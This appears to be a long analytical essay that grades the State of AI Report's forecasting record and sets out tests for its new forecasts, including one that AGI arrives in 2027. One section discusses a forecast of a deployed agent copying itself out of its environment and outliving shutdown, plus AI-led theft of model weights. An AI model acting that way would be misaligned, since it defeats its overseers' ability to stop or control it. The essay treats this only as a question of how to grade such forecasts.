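A forecast from 2021 is an even clearer case, because the scorecard lists it as a hit although it missed both of its numerical conditions. The forecast was that a small image-recognition model would match the 90.88% accuracy of the best existing one with a tenth of its 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth. That result exactly fits the team's own definition of a partial.

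Three more hits look doubtful:

- The authors expected AI agents to surpass human performance in large, rich games. The scorecard says only that two systems made "progress in this direction".
- Benaich forecast in 2023 that an AI-generated song would enter one of two major charts. His evidence was a song from before the forecast and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- He also forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips. The 2024 slides broadened this to "acquires or builds", and the reason for the hit mentions companies building their own chips but no acquisition.

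The record would still look respectable if all five of these hits became partials. The strict rate would fall from 48% to 41%, and the rate with half credit would fall from 57% to 54%.

The chip forecast also contradicts the accuracy page, which says the team never edits a forecast's wording after publication. The same page says the team never quietly revises grades, but the 2025 blog post lists the forecast about a softer EU AI Act as a "no", and the scorecard now lists it as a partial. Either the blogger simplified the original grade or somebody changed it later.

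One of the two hits from 2025 is questionable as well. Benaich forecast that a major lab would lean "back into" releasing frontier models openly to please the administration. Poolside and Reflection are much smaller than the three leading labs, NVIDIA is mainly a chip maker, and the scorecard contains no evidence of anyone's motive. If this forecast were graded as a partial, the 2025 batch would have only one hit.

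### What a hit rate can't show

Benaich doesn't give a probability for each forecast, so nobody can tell whether he is well calibrated. If he were, about 70% of the events he considers 70% likely would happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score is a common measure that uses probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, and five of the events happen.

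| Stated probabilities | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for the five that happen, 20% for the others | 50% | 0.04 |
| 50% for all ten | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% for all ten | 50% | 0.41 |

The first person knew a lot about which events would happen, the second claimed to know nothing, and the third was badly overconfident. If each had published only the list of events, as Benaich does, their records would look identical.

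Others did put probabilities on his 2025 forecasts. The blog post gives estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, such as 74% for the Chinese leaderboard lead and 14% for the Twitch game. On the five forecasts that were clear hits or misses, GPT-5 Pro's Brier score was 0.16. Most of its error came from the open-model forecast, which it had given a 22% chance. The score would have been 0.05 if Benaich had graded that forecast a miss, so even a good scoring rule depends on fair grading.

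A hit rate also depends on how difficult the questions are. Benaich's team says it prefers to forecast unlikely events, since predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". Many of the forecasts are of unlikely events, but the hits also include the predictions that NVIDIA's challengers would make little headway and that global AI governance would make limited progress.

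People disagreed about how difficult the 2025 forecasts were. *The Year AI Went Industrial* called most of them "matters of course" and gave three examples, but one turned out to be a miss and the other two were partials. The blogger called the batch "aggressive" and reported that GPT-5 Pro predicted about three would be correct. The batch had two hits, or 4.5 points if partials get half credit, so whether it beat that prediction depends on how partials are counted.

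The 2020 forecasts allow a cleaner comparison with outside expectations. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 31 people predicted how many of the eight forecasts the authors would later judge true. *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) gives their median as four and the result as five. The forecasts did slightly better than outsiders expected, but only if the one about a 10-trillion-parameter model is counted as correct.

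Benaich deserves credit for publishing the record that makes all these objections possible. Few publications about AI grade their own forecasts openly, and even fewer keep the failed ones online for eight years, with a reason for each and a downloadable file. The AI Futures Project also grades its forecasts openly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in its scenario.

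In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the AI critic Gary Marcus also grades himself, and counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, about twice Benaich's strict rate. But several of those predictions were that existing weaknesses, such as unreliable models, would persist, while Benaich usually has to name something new that will happen within a year. Readers can vote on Benaich's nine new forecasts online, which will give an outside estimate of their difficulty, but he has again published no probabilities of his own.

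## Eight forecasts that can be checked by October 2027

Eight of the nine new forecasts describe an event that could happen before Benaich grades them in October 2027. The new forecasts need tests for what counts as a hit, like the one State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* gave for last year's shopping forecast. Agents had to complete the purchases themselves, so sales they only influenced didn't count.

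Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, rates each forecast by how easily public documents could settle it a year from now.

| Forecast | What could settle it | Lee's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule on liability for agents' purchases | The networks' rulebooks | Easy |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents | The text of the law | Easy |
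| A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal share move on retail investors' agents | An official report or statement | Easy |
| US labs launch frontier cyberdefense products | Product announcements | Easy |
| An AI-led attack steals a closed frontier model's complete weights | Disclosure by the lab or investigators | Medium |
| A deployed agent copies itself and outlives the original | An incident report | Medium |
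| An agent halves its failure rate after a month of work | A company's test results | Hard |
| An autonomous AI team beats human-led research | A published contest | Hard |

The ratings are sensible, but even a public document can leave room for argument, and Visa's latest rulebook already does.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

In an example from FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a customer asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Nobody stole the card, and the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Card networks distinguish between purchases the customer makes in the moment and charges a merchant makes later with the customer's prior permission. A purchase that an agent makes weeks after the customer's request fits neither category.

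In the United States, the customer's rights depend on the type of card. A credit card purchase arguably counts as authorized even if the agent went beyond its instructions, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The customer can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. A customer who uses a debit card may be liable for the agent's mistakes, because federal limits on liability may not apply when someone has handed over their card details. CBA, an association of American banks, warns that such mistakes could be costly.

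A network rule could put the loss on the customer, the merchant, the bank that issued the card or the company behind the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. American Express has promised to protect its cardholders from errors by registered agents, but the forecast names only Visa and Mastercard.

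Visa has come close to fulfilling this forecast. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling card disputes, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules include a clause making cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider, but set no procedure for disputes about agents. The clause therefore seems to fulfil the forecast only partly, and it shouldn't count at all if Visa already had it before Benaich published on 8 October. Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents in April, according to FBT Gibbons.

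A proper dispute rule would also need evidence that current dispute systems don't collect. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight while staying within its limit of $500 at travel merchants. To decide who is at fault, a bank would need to know what the customer asked for and how the agent interpreted it.

Agents make enough mistakes to cause disputes. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who hadn't mentioned every requirement. The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and the best model failed 17.8%. A model could fail by asking too few questions, so not every failure would have led to an unwanted purchase.

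But few people let agents pay yet. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that customers were using AI to shop but not to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has been able to pay with Visa cards since June, but only at approved retailers and with spending limits and mandatory approvals. Customers who have approved a purchase have less reason to dispute it, so the networks may not be in a hurry.

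Readers can check the outcome in the networks' public rulebooks, although Visa's public edition (2024) left some parts out. Card networks make most of their changes in the spring and fall, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026). Spring 2027 is therefore the best opportunity for a rule change, since the fall changes may arrive just as Benaich is grading.

### A right to cancel by agent

Many companies make it easier to subscribe than to cancel. An agent could fill in the forms and wait in the queue for customer service, but the company can block automated visitors or insist on speaking to the customer. Benaich forecasts that at least one state will pass a law against this.

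Businesses reasonably object that somebody could use an agent to cancel another person's insurance, or to file thousands of false refund claims at almost no cost. A workable law would probably let a business check that the agent has the customer's permission. California's privacy law offers a model. It lets consumers use an authorized agent to ask a company to delete their data, and it lets the company ask for proof of permission.

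The forecast covers both cancellations and claims, so a law on cancellations alone would make it only partly correct. A bill that the legislature passes but the governor vetoes would be harder to grade. Nearly all state legislatures meet in the first half of 2027, so the outcome should be fairly clear by summer.

According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK in November dealt specifically with purchases by agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first. A state could move faster on cancellations, since it would only need to extend its existing consumer rules.

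### Blaming agents for a share move

AI agents trading for private investors could move a share price without anyone planning it, because many of them would run on the same few models and read the same news. Suppose 20,000 agents each sell $1,000 of shares in a small company after an alarming headline. Those sales would total $20 million within minutes. If that is as much as the shares normally trade in a day, the price could fall sharply, which might lead other agents to sell.

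The forecast requires a US regulator or exchange to attribute such a move to agents, which is harder than noticing it. An exchange can see which broker sent an order, but not necessarily whether a person or an agent made the decision. If thousands of people ask a chatbot for advice and then place the orders themselves, their trades may look the same as trades made by agents. People can also trade in the same direction without AI, as small investors did when they drove up GameStop's shares in January 2021.

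Regulators also take months to publish their findings. The official report on the "flash crash" of May 2010 came out almost five months later, and the report on GameStop took about nine. If agents caused a crash in the summer of 2027, the explanation might come after Benaich had graded the forecast.

Lee rates this forecast as easy to grade because an official statement either exists or doesn't. But the lack of a statement would be weak evidence that agents had not moved any share price.

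### Cyberdefense products

American labs have a reason to sell defensive products, because filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face when it tried to investigate July's attack, and other victims may have the same problem. A lab could offer a model with fewer filters to customers whose identity it has checked, or a service that finds and repairs security flaws. Benaich writes of this forecast, "I don't see any other way around this."

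In April, six months before the forecast, Anthropic had already given about 40 chosen companies access to Mythos Preview through a limited program. For the forecast to be clearly correct, at least two US labs should launch products after 8 October that any qualified defender can buy. Each product should also use one of its lab's most capable models, since the forecast includes the word "frontier".

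This forecast is probably the easiest of the eight to get right, because the companies control the outcome and security products are in demand. A lenient grader could also count it as correct if a lab relabeled an existing security tool as a defense against frontier AI.

### Theft and escaped copies

The two other security forecasts depend on somebody discovering an incident and making it public.

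The first forecast is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. A thief, such as a foreign government or a competitor, could then run the model without paying for its development, and the lab could not monitor how anyone used the stolen copy. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If closed models are of similar size, a thief would have to move a lot of data, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

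In July's attack on Hugging Face, the agents took code repositories rather than a closed model's weights, so it does not count as a theft of this kind. A theft by human hackers who used AI for some of the work might not count either, because the forecast requires AI to lead the attack. Investigators would need detailed records to determine whether it did.

A lab might not announce a theft, although US rules require listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The government can delay that report on national security grounds. A careful thief could also keep the weights secret, and the lab might never find out. Without a disclosure, Benaich would have to grade the forecast a miss, even if weights had been stolen.

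The second forecast is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep working after someone shuts down the original. An agent consists of a model, a harness and a record of its work. If the model is open-weight, the agent could in principle copy all three to another computer. If the model is closed, the agent might copy only the harness and the record, and the copy would still have to send its requests to the developer's computers. The developer could then stop the copy by blocking its account. Benaich's team will have to decide whether such a partial copy counts as the agent copying itself.

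The word "deployed" probably rules out agents in a laboratory test, including those that attacked Hugging Face. Backups and extra copies that people start on purpose shouldn't count either.

If a company finds a copy and quickly shuts it down together with the original, nobody will know whether the copy would have kept working. The forecast would then count as partly fulfilled, with an incident report as evidence. A copy that nobody notices would come closer to what Benaich describes, but his team would have no evidence for grading the forecast.

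### An agent that learns on the job

A model's weights normally stay the same after its release, so an agent can repeat a mistake unless something outside the weights has recorded what went wrong. *Continual learning* is the ability to keep improving from experience after the initial training. Benaich forecasts that a month of work for customers will make an agent fail half as often on tasks it hasn't seen before, without a "model upgrade".

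An agent can learn in this sense by keeping notes. It might record that a customer's invoices use European dates, or save a working procedure for closing the monthly accounts. The harness would then add the relevant notes to the agent's context next time. A developer can also continue training the model on the customer's work. This can make the model worse at things it used to do well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It's unclear whether retraining would count as a "model upgrade".

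A fairer test than comparing the first week with the last would be to give the same new tasks to two copies of the agent at the end of the month, one with everything it has learned and one without. The weekly comparison is a poor test because the tasks may have become easier and the customer may have learned to write better instructions. If each copy attempts 400 tasks, and the fresh copy fails 80 while the experienced copy fails 40, the failure rate has halved from 20% to 10%.

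Even then, the true reduction in failures is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 29% to 65% if the two sets of results are treated as independent. With 50 tasks, 10 failures against 5 would be very weak evidence of improvement, because the experienced copy could be worse.

Small tests also make it easy to find apparent successes. Suppose a company tests its agents on 50 tasks at each of 50 customers, before and after the month, and the agents learn nothing in between. If every agent fails about 20% of the time, failures will appear to halve at two or three customers by luck alone. A company that published only those cases would seem to have fulfilled the forecast.

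The tasks must also differ meaningfully from those the agent has already done. An agent that has processed 500 invoices from one supplier should do well on the 501st, but a different supplier's invoices would better test whether it has learned something general.

Halving the failure rate is a demanding target. In the GLM-5.1 experiment, the best harness cut failures from 47.5% to 34.5% of attempts, a reduction of 27%. Halving them would have meant reaching about 24%. The researchers built that harness, whereas Benaich's forecast is about an agent that improves through its own work. If engineers rewrite the harness during the month, the agent may fail less often without learning anything.

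### A fair contest between researchers

The eighth forecast is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research with equal time and compute. Benaich sees this as a test of whether models can have better research taste than the best researchers. Lee asks who will decide what "beats" means, and the other conditions need to be defined just as carefully.

A fair contest could work like this:

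1. Both teams start with the same model, data and code, and try to build the best model they can within a fixed size.
2. The human team can use AI agents, as researchers already do, but people make the decisions.
3. All computing counts toward the limit, including what the agents use to think.
4. An outside organization scores the results with tests that neither team has seen.

The third rule matters because human thinking uses no chips. If each team has 100,000 chip-hours and the AI team uses 30,000 of them on reasoning, it has 70,000 left for training and experiments. Any chip-hours used by the human team's AI assistants also count against that team's total.

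"Equal time" is ambiguous too. A week has 168 hours, and a person might work 40 of them, so with equal calendar time each agent gets about four times as many working hours as each researcher. That is a good reason to use AI, but it makes a win by the agents weaker evidence of better judgment.

The hardest part is letting the AI team set its own agenda while keeping the results comparable. Organizers who specify a goal choose part of the agenda themselves, but without a goal, one team may improve training while the other works on memory, and judges will have to decide which result matters more. A broad goal, such as the best model of a given size, is a reasonable compromise because each team still chooses its own problems and methods.

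The organizers would also need to repeat the contest, because an AI that was only as good as the human team would win a single contest half the time. It would win five out of five only about 3% of the time. The human teams should include strong researchers, since beating a weak team would be little evidence about research at a frontier lab.

Anthropic's alignment experiment in August met some of these conditions, but people chose which failures the agents worked on, so the agents did not set their own agenda. A frontier lab would be best placed to run the full contest, but it might keep the results private if the AI team found something valuable. If it announced a win, outsiders would need the teams' instructions, computing records and failed runs to judge whether the contest was fair.

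## The forecast that AGI arrives in 2027

On its predictions page, State of AI Report lists its ninth forecast, under research, as "AGI 2027," with no definition or probability. Another of its web pages adds only that AI is progressing so fast that the team expects AGI in 2027, according to Lee. The launch essay presents three of the nine forecasts, but not this one, and never uses the term AGI.

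Outside coverage gave the forecast more prominence than Benaich did. PyTorchKR put "AGI 2027" in its headline, next to the three-lab race and the security incidents, and Lee made it the focus of an article. A reader who saw only the headline could easily assume that Benaich argues for the date in the 244 slides.

The deadline is also unclear. Benaich will grade the forecasts in October 2027, almost three months before the year ends. If AGI arrived that November, he might already have graded a correct forecast as a miss.

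### Can anyone grade it?

Lee thinks the forecast that AGI arrives in 2027 can't be graded, because Benaich grades forecasts by their conditions and this one has none. Next October, one person could say that AGI is already here and another that it is far off, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lee found last year's failed shopping forecast more useful, because its 5% threshold at least showed that agents were making purchases, but not many.

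One reply he considers is that "AGI 2027" is more a declaration than a measurement, made for the year of the tenth edition, and so shouldn't be scored. This defense is weak because Benaich listed the forecast with the other eight, and his site counts it among its 78 predictions. State of AI Report also sets a stricter standard in its discussion of old forecasts that came true too late: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast."

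Researchers disagree about what AGI is, and the choice of definition largely determines the date, so leaving the term undefined might be more honest. But whoever grades the forecast will still have to choose a definition, and by then they will know what the models can do. Benaich could have avoided this problem by giving two or three definitions with a date for each.

Lee proposes judging AGI by how deeply AI has entered everyday life, including how much people delegate to it and whether they could go back to living without it. That test measures adoption more than intelligence, since electricity would also do well on it.

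Benaich also gives no probability, so he could mean only that 2027 is the most likely year, or he could be 90% sure that AGI will arrive then. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive then.

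### The case for 2027

Benaich gives no argument for the date, but his evidence on the pace of progress supports one. Models are close to the maximum scores on benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work. A month after the forecast, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which strengthened the case.

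If that pace continued, the 14 months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2027 would bring as much progress as 28 months at the old pace. That is about one and a half times the progress made in METR's 19-month comparison period, which began before reasoning models existed. The pace could rise further if AI keeps taking over more of the research. The labs' revenue is also growing fast enough to pay for a lot more computing.

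Better harnesses could add to this even if the models don't change. Benaich calls today's abilities "spiky", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. But he expects "many of today's weaknesses to be learned away" as models and harnesses improve together. If he is right, a model that already proves hard theorems might become competent at ordinary office work in only a year or so.

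### The missing step

The argument assumes that fast progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to everything else. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. AI improves quickly at coding because a program can check each attempt, which suits reinforcement learning. There is no automatic way to judge, within minutes, whether a manager handled a difficult supplier well.

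The best-known measure of progress has the same limitation. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human professional would need. It doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has since doubled about every four. By July, the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin gives four reasons not to read too much into this:

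- The tasks are mostly cleanly specified software, security and machine learning work, probably what AI does best.
- Coding is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the labs' staff do.
- The people METR timed were new to the software. Someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks.
- Half the time is not often enough to replace anyone. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its time horizon and never completes another third.

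The third point alone could delay the forecast by about a year. If experienced staff needed a tenth of the time on every task, a 20-hour horizon would become a two-hour one. Getting back to 20 hours would take 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the current rate.

Tests of messy work are still rare and small. Wiblin describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and he reports that models still struggle with such complex work. He recorded his review in July, before this autumn's models came out, but those models also fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks.

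People can therefore agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI by decades. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But Epoch AI notes that someone could expect the same gains and consider them weaker evidence of progress toward AGI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

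If an agent halved its failure rate after a month with a customer, as Benaich forecasts, that would be better evidence than more high scores on coding tests, which wouldn't settle their disagreement. Most people's work involves learning on the job.

### An expert panel's answer: 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

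1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

Respondents estimated when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

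The headline date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s, so the typical expert must consider AGI in 2027 very unlikely.

The panel's dates could be too late for several reasons. A majority might take years to agree that a system meets such a demanding definition. A footnote also describes the target as beating "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile, and any panelists who had that in mind would have chosen later years. The survey closed on 11 May, before most of the evidence Benaich relies on appeared. The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*,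 asked about the effects of faster or slower progress, but its list of topics doesn't include a new date for AGI.

The panel has also underestimated progress on questions that are easier to check. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025.

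### The AI Futures Project's answer: 2027

The AI Futures Project, several of whose members co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers could still be useful, and the AI could be bad at everything except coding.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. New data had convinced him that time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

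A simple calculation shows that such assumptions can move the date by about two years. In May, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until June 2029. With the old requirement and doubling time, it would take until about May 2031. Earlier dates, including Kokotajlo's own, require the doublings to get faster.

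By August, the forecasters were unhappy with this method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but it is hard to measure, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

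METR's report then changed their forecast much more. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher*, probably in 2027, unless the labs or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

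The new date depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. The group calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But if the total speed-up were only 1.3 times, which METR considers possible, AI alone would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and says its modeling may contain errors.

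By July, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the pace in its April 2025 scenario, up from its earlier estimate of 65%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to December 2028. The project expects slower growth in computing and staff to push these dates back somewhat, before accounting for AI's help with research.

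The scorecard and the November update can both be right, because the scorecard measured overall progress and the update concerns how much AI speeds up that progress. Neither predicts AGI as LEAP defines it, because a superhuman AI researcher might not be useful to a lawyer or a head teacher. The group expects such an AI to improve itself quickly, and other abilities might follow. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Even if coding were automated as early as 2027, general ability might not follow by that December.

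Lee's comparison used the April dates, which the group had replaced a few days before he published. Others have changed their forecasts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

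### Who has been wrong so far

Todd compared recent forecasts, including his own, with what happened over 18 months. Almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions were quite accurate if one assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
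|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

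Todd counts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as solving the famous problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their estimate was off by almost three decades.

These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts that put AGI far off merely because progress has usually been slow. But Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People underestimated AI most on tests with clear answers and on how much customers would spend, but that doesn't show that they also underestimated its progress on messy work.

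Stanford's AI100 panel argues that *scaling*, or training with ever more data and computing power, drove the past five years' advances but is reaching its limits. Constantin reports the panel's view that new high-quality data is running short and the computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

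The panel's objection to the 2027 forecast is weaker than it sounds. Reasoning models already account for much of the progress since late 2024, and AI systems that do research might help find better algorithms. The objection would count against 2027 if the new methods turned out to need many years of human work, but METR's estimate is some evidence that they haven't so far.

Marcus rejects the date. At the start of 2026 he wrote, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." His reasons were that language models still make things up, that agents are unreliable and that scaling brings diminishing returns. He expects more from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules.

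His point about reliability still has force, because even GPT-6.2 Astra often guesses when it doesn't know a fact. But part of his case now looks weaker. He doubted that many people would still publicly defend the forecast of AGI by 2027, and ten months later the AI Futures Project was predicting a superhuman AI researcher for that year. According to Todd, Marcus also called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Marcus could still be right about AGI, and he will be if even one important ability is still missing at the end of 2027.

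### Three definitions, three verdicts

Whether the models available in December 2026 count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. The table applies three definitions to them: LEAP's, the median-human standard in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, and the economic standard in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which is that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible.

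| Definition | What AI has to match | Does it now? | By the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Strong professionals in every desk job, at limited cost | No | Unlikely |
| Median human | A typical person | Arguably | Plausible |
| Economic | All human work, including physical work | No, by a wide margin | Very unlikely |

The models fail LEAP's definition on ability, because they must meet its standard in every desk occupation. They still fall short on Epoch AI's office tasks, for example, and on the software changes in FrontierCode 2.0. LEAP's cost limit, five times the human cost, is probably not the obstacle. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, which is within the limit for any task that would take a professional earning $60 an hour more than about five minutes.

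The answer is different under the median-human standard, because a typical person is not a professional at most things. Few adults can write a working program or solve a research problem in physics, and the leading models can do both. Fable 5.2 would probably beat most people on a random selection of written tasks. But a typical person can learn a new job over several weeks and remember last month's mistakes. Current agents rely on notes to do this, and they do it poorly. AGI has probably arrived if it means matching the median human at *most* intellectual tasks, but if it means *nearly all* of them, models still lack a few ordinary abilities, which a good solution to memory and learning could supply next year.

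The economic definition is much harder to meet because it covers the work of plumbers, nurses and cooks. Skild's S1 robot still needed a person to correct its failures, so automating every occupation within 13 months would require an extraordinary advance in robotics. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027 without meeting this definition or LEAP's.

Benaich could therefore defend a hit even if AI barely improved, and a critic could defend a miss even if it transformed office work.

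### A wording that could be graded

Others have tried to make such forecasts testable. In a New Year letter for 2026 in The Batch, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test to give companies a clear target before they claim AGI. A forum post, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades a 2024 essay of the same name that also predicted AGI by 2027. By the post's standard, the forecast will be wrong if no system has demonstrably automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research by 1 January 2028. The deadline is clear, but some people would say Claude's 26% already counts as a meaningful fraction.

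The cheapest solution for Benaich would be to borrow LEAP's definition and forecast that a majority of its panel will agree by the end of 2027 that AGI exists. Grading would then need only one survey question, though the panel might be slow to recognize an AGI that had just appeared. A direct test would be better:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI system that any business can buy will complete at least 90% of 1,000 desk-work tasks at least as well as a typical professional in the relevant job, for no more than five times the professional's cost.

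An outside organization would choose 20 desk occupations at random and collect 50 real tasks from each, lasting from an hour to a month. It would keep the tasks secret and include many that no program can grade. Experienced professionals would compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. A system would also need at least 75% in every occupation, so that it couldn't pass on coding and mathematics alone.

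With 1,000 tasks, luck would usually change the overall score by no more than 2 percentage points. A system with a true success rate of 90% in every job would fall below the 75% floor in at least one job, through bad luck, only about once in 50 tests. If the average task took a person 20 hours at $60 an hour, the human work for comparison would cost $1.2 million, which is too much for Air Street's small research team but little for a frontier lab.

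A score of 80% to 90% could count as partially correct, and Benaich would grade the forecast in January 2028. He could leave the original two words unchanged and publish a test and a probability next to them now, before anyone knows what next year's models can do.
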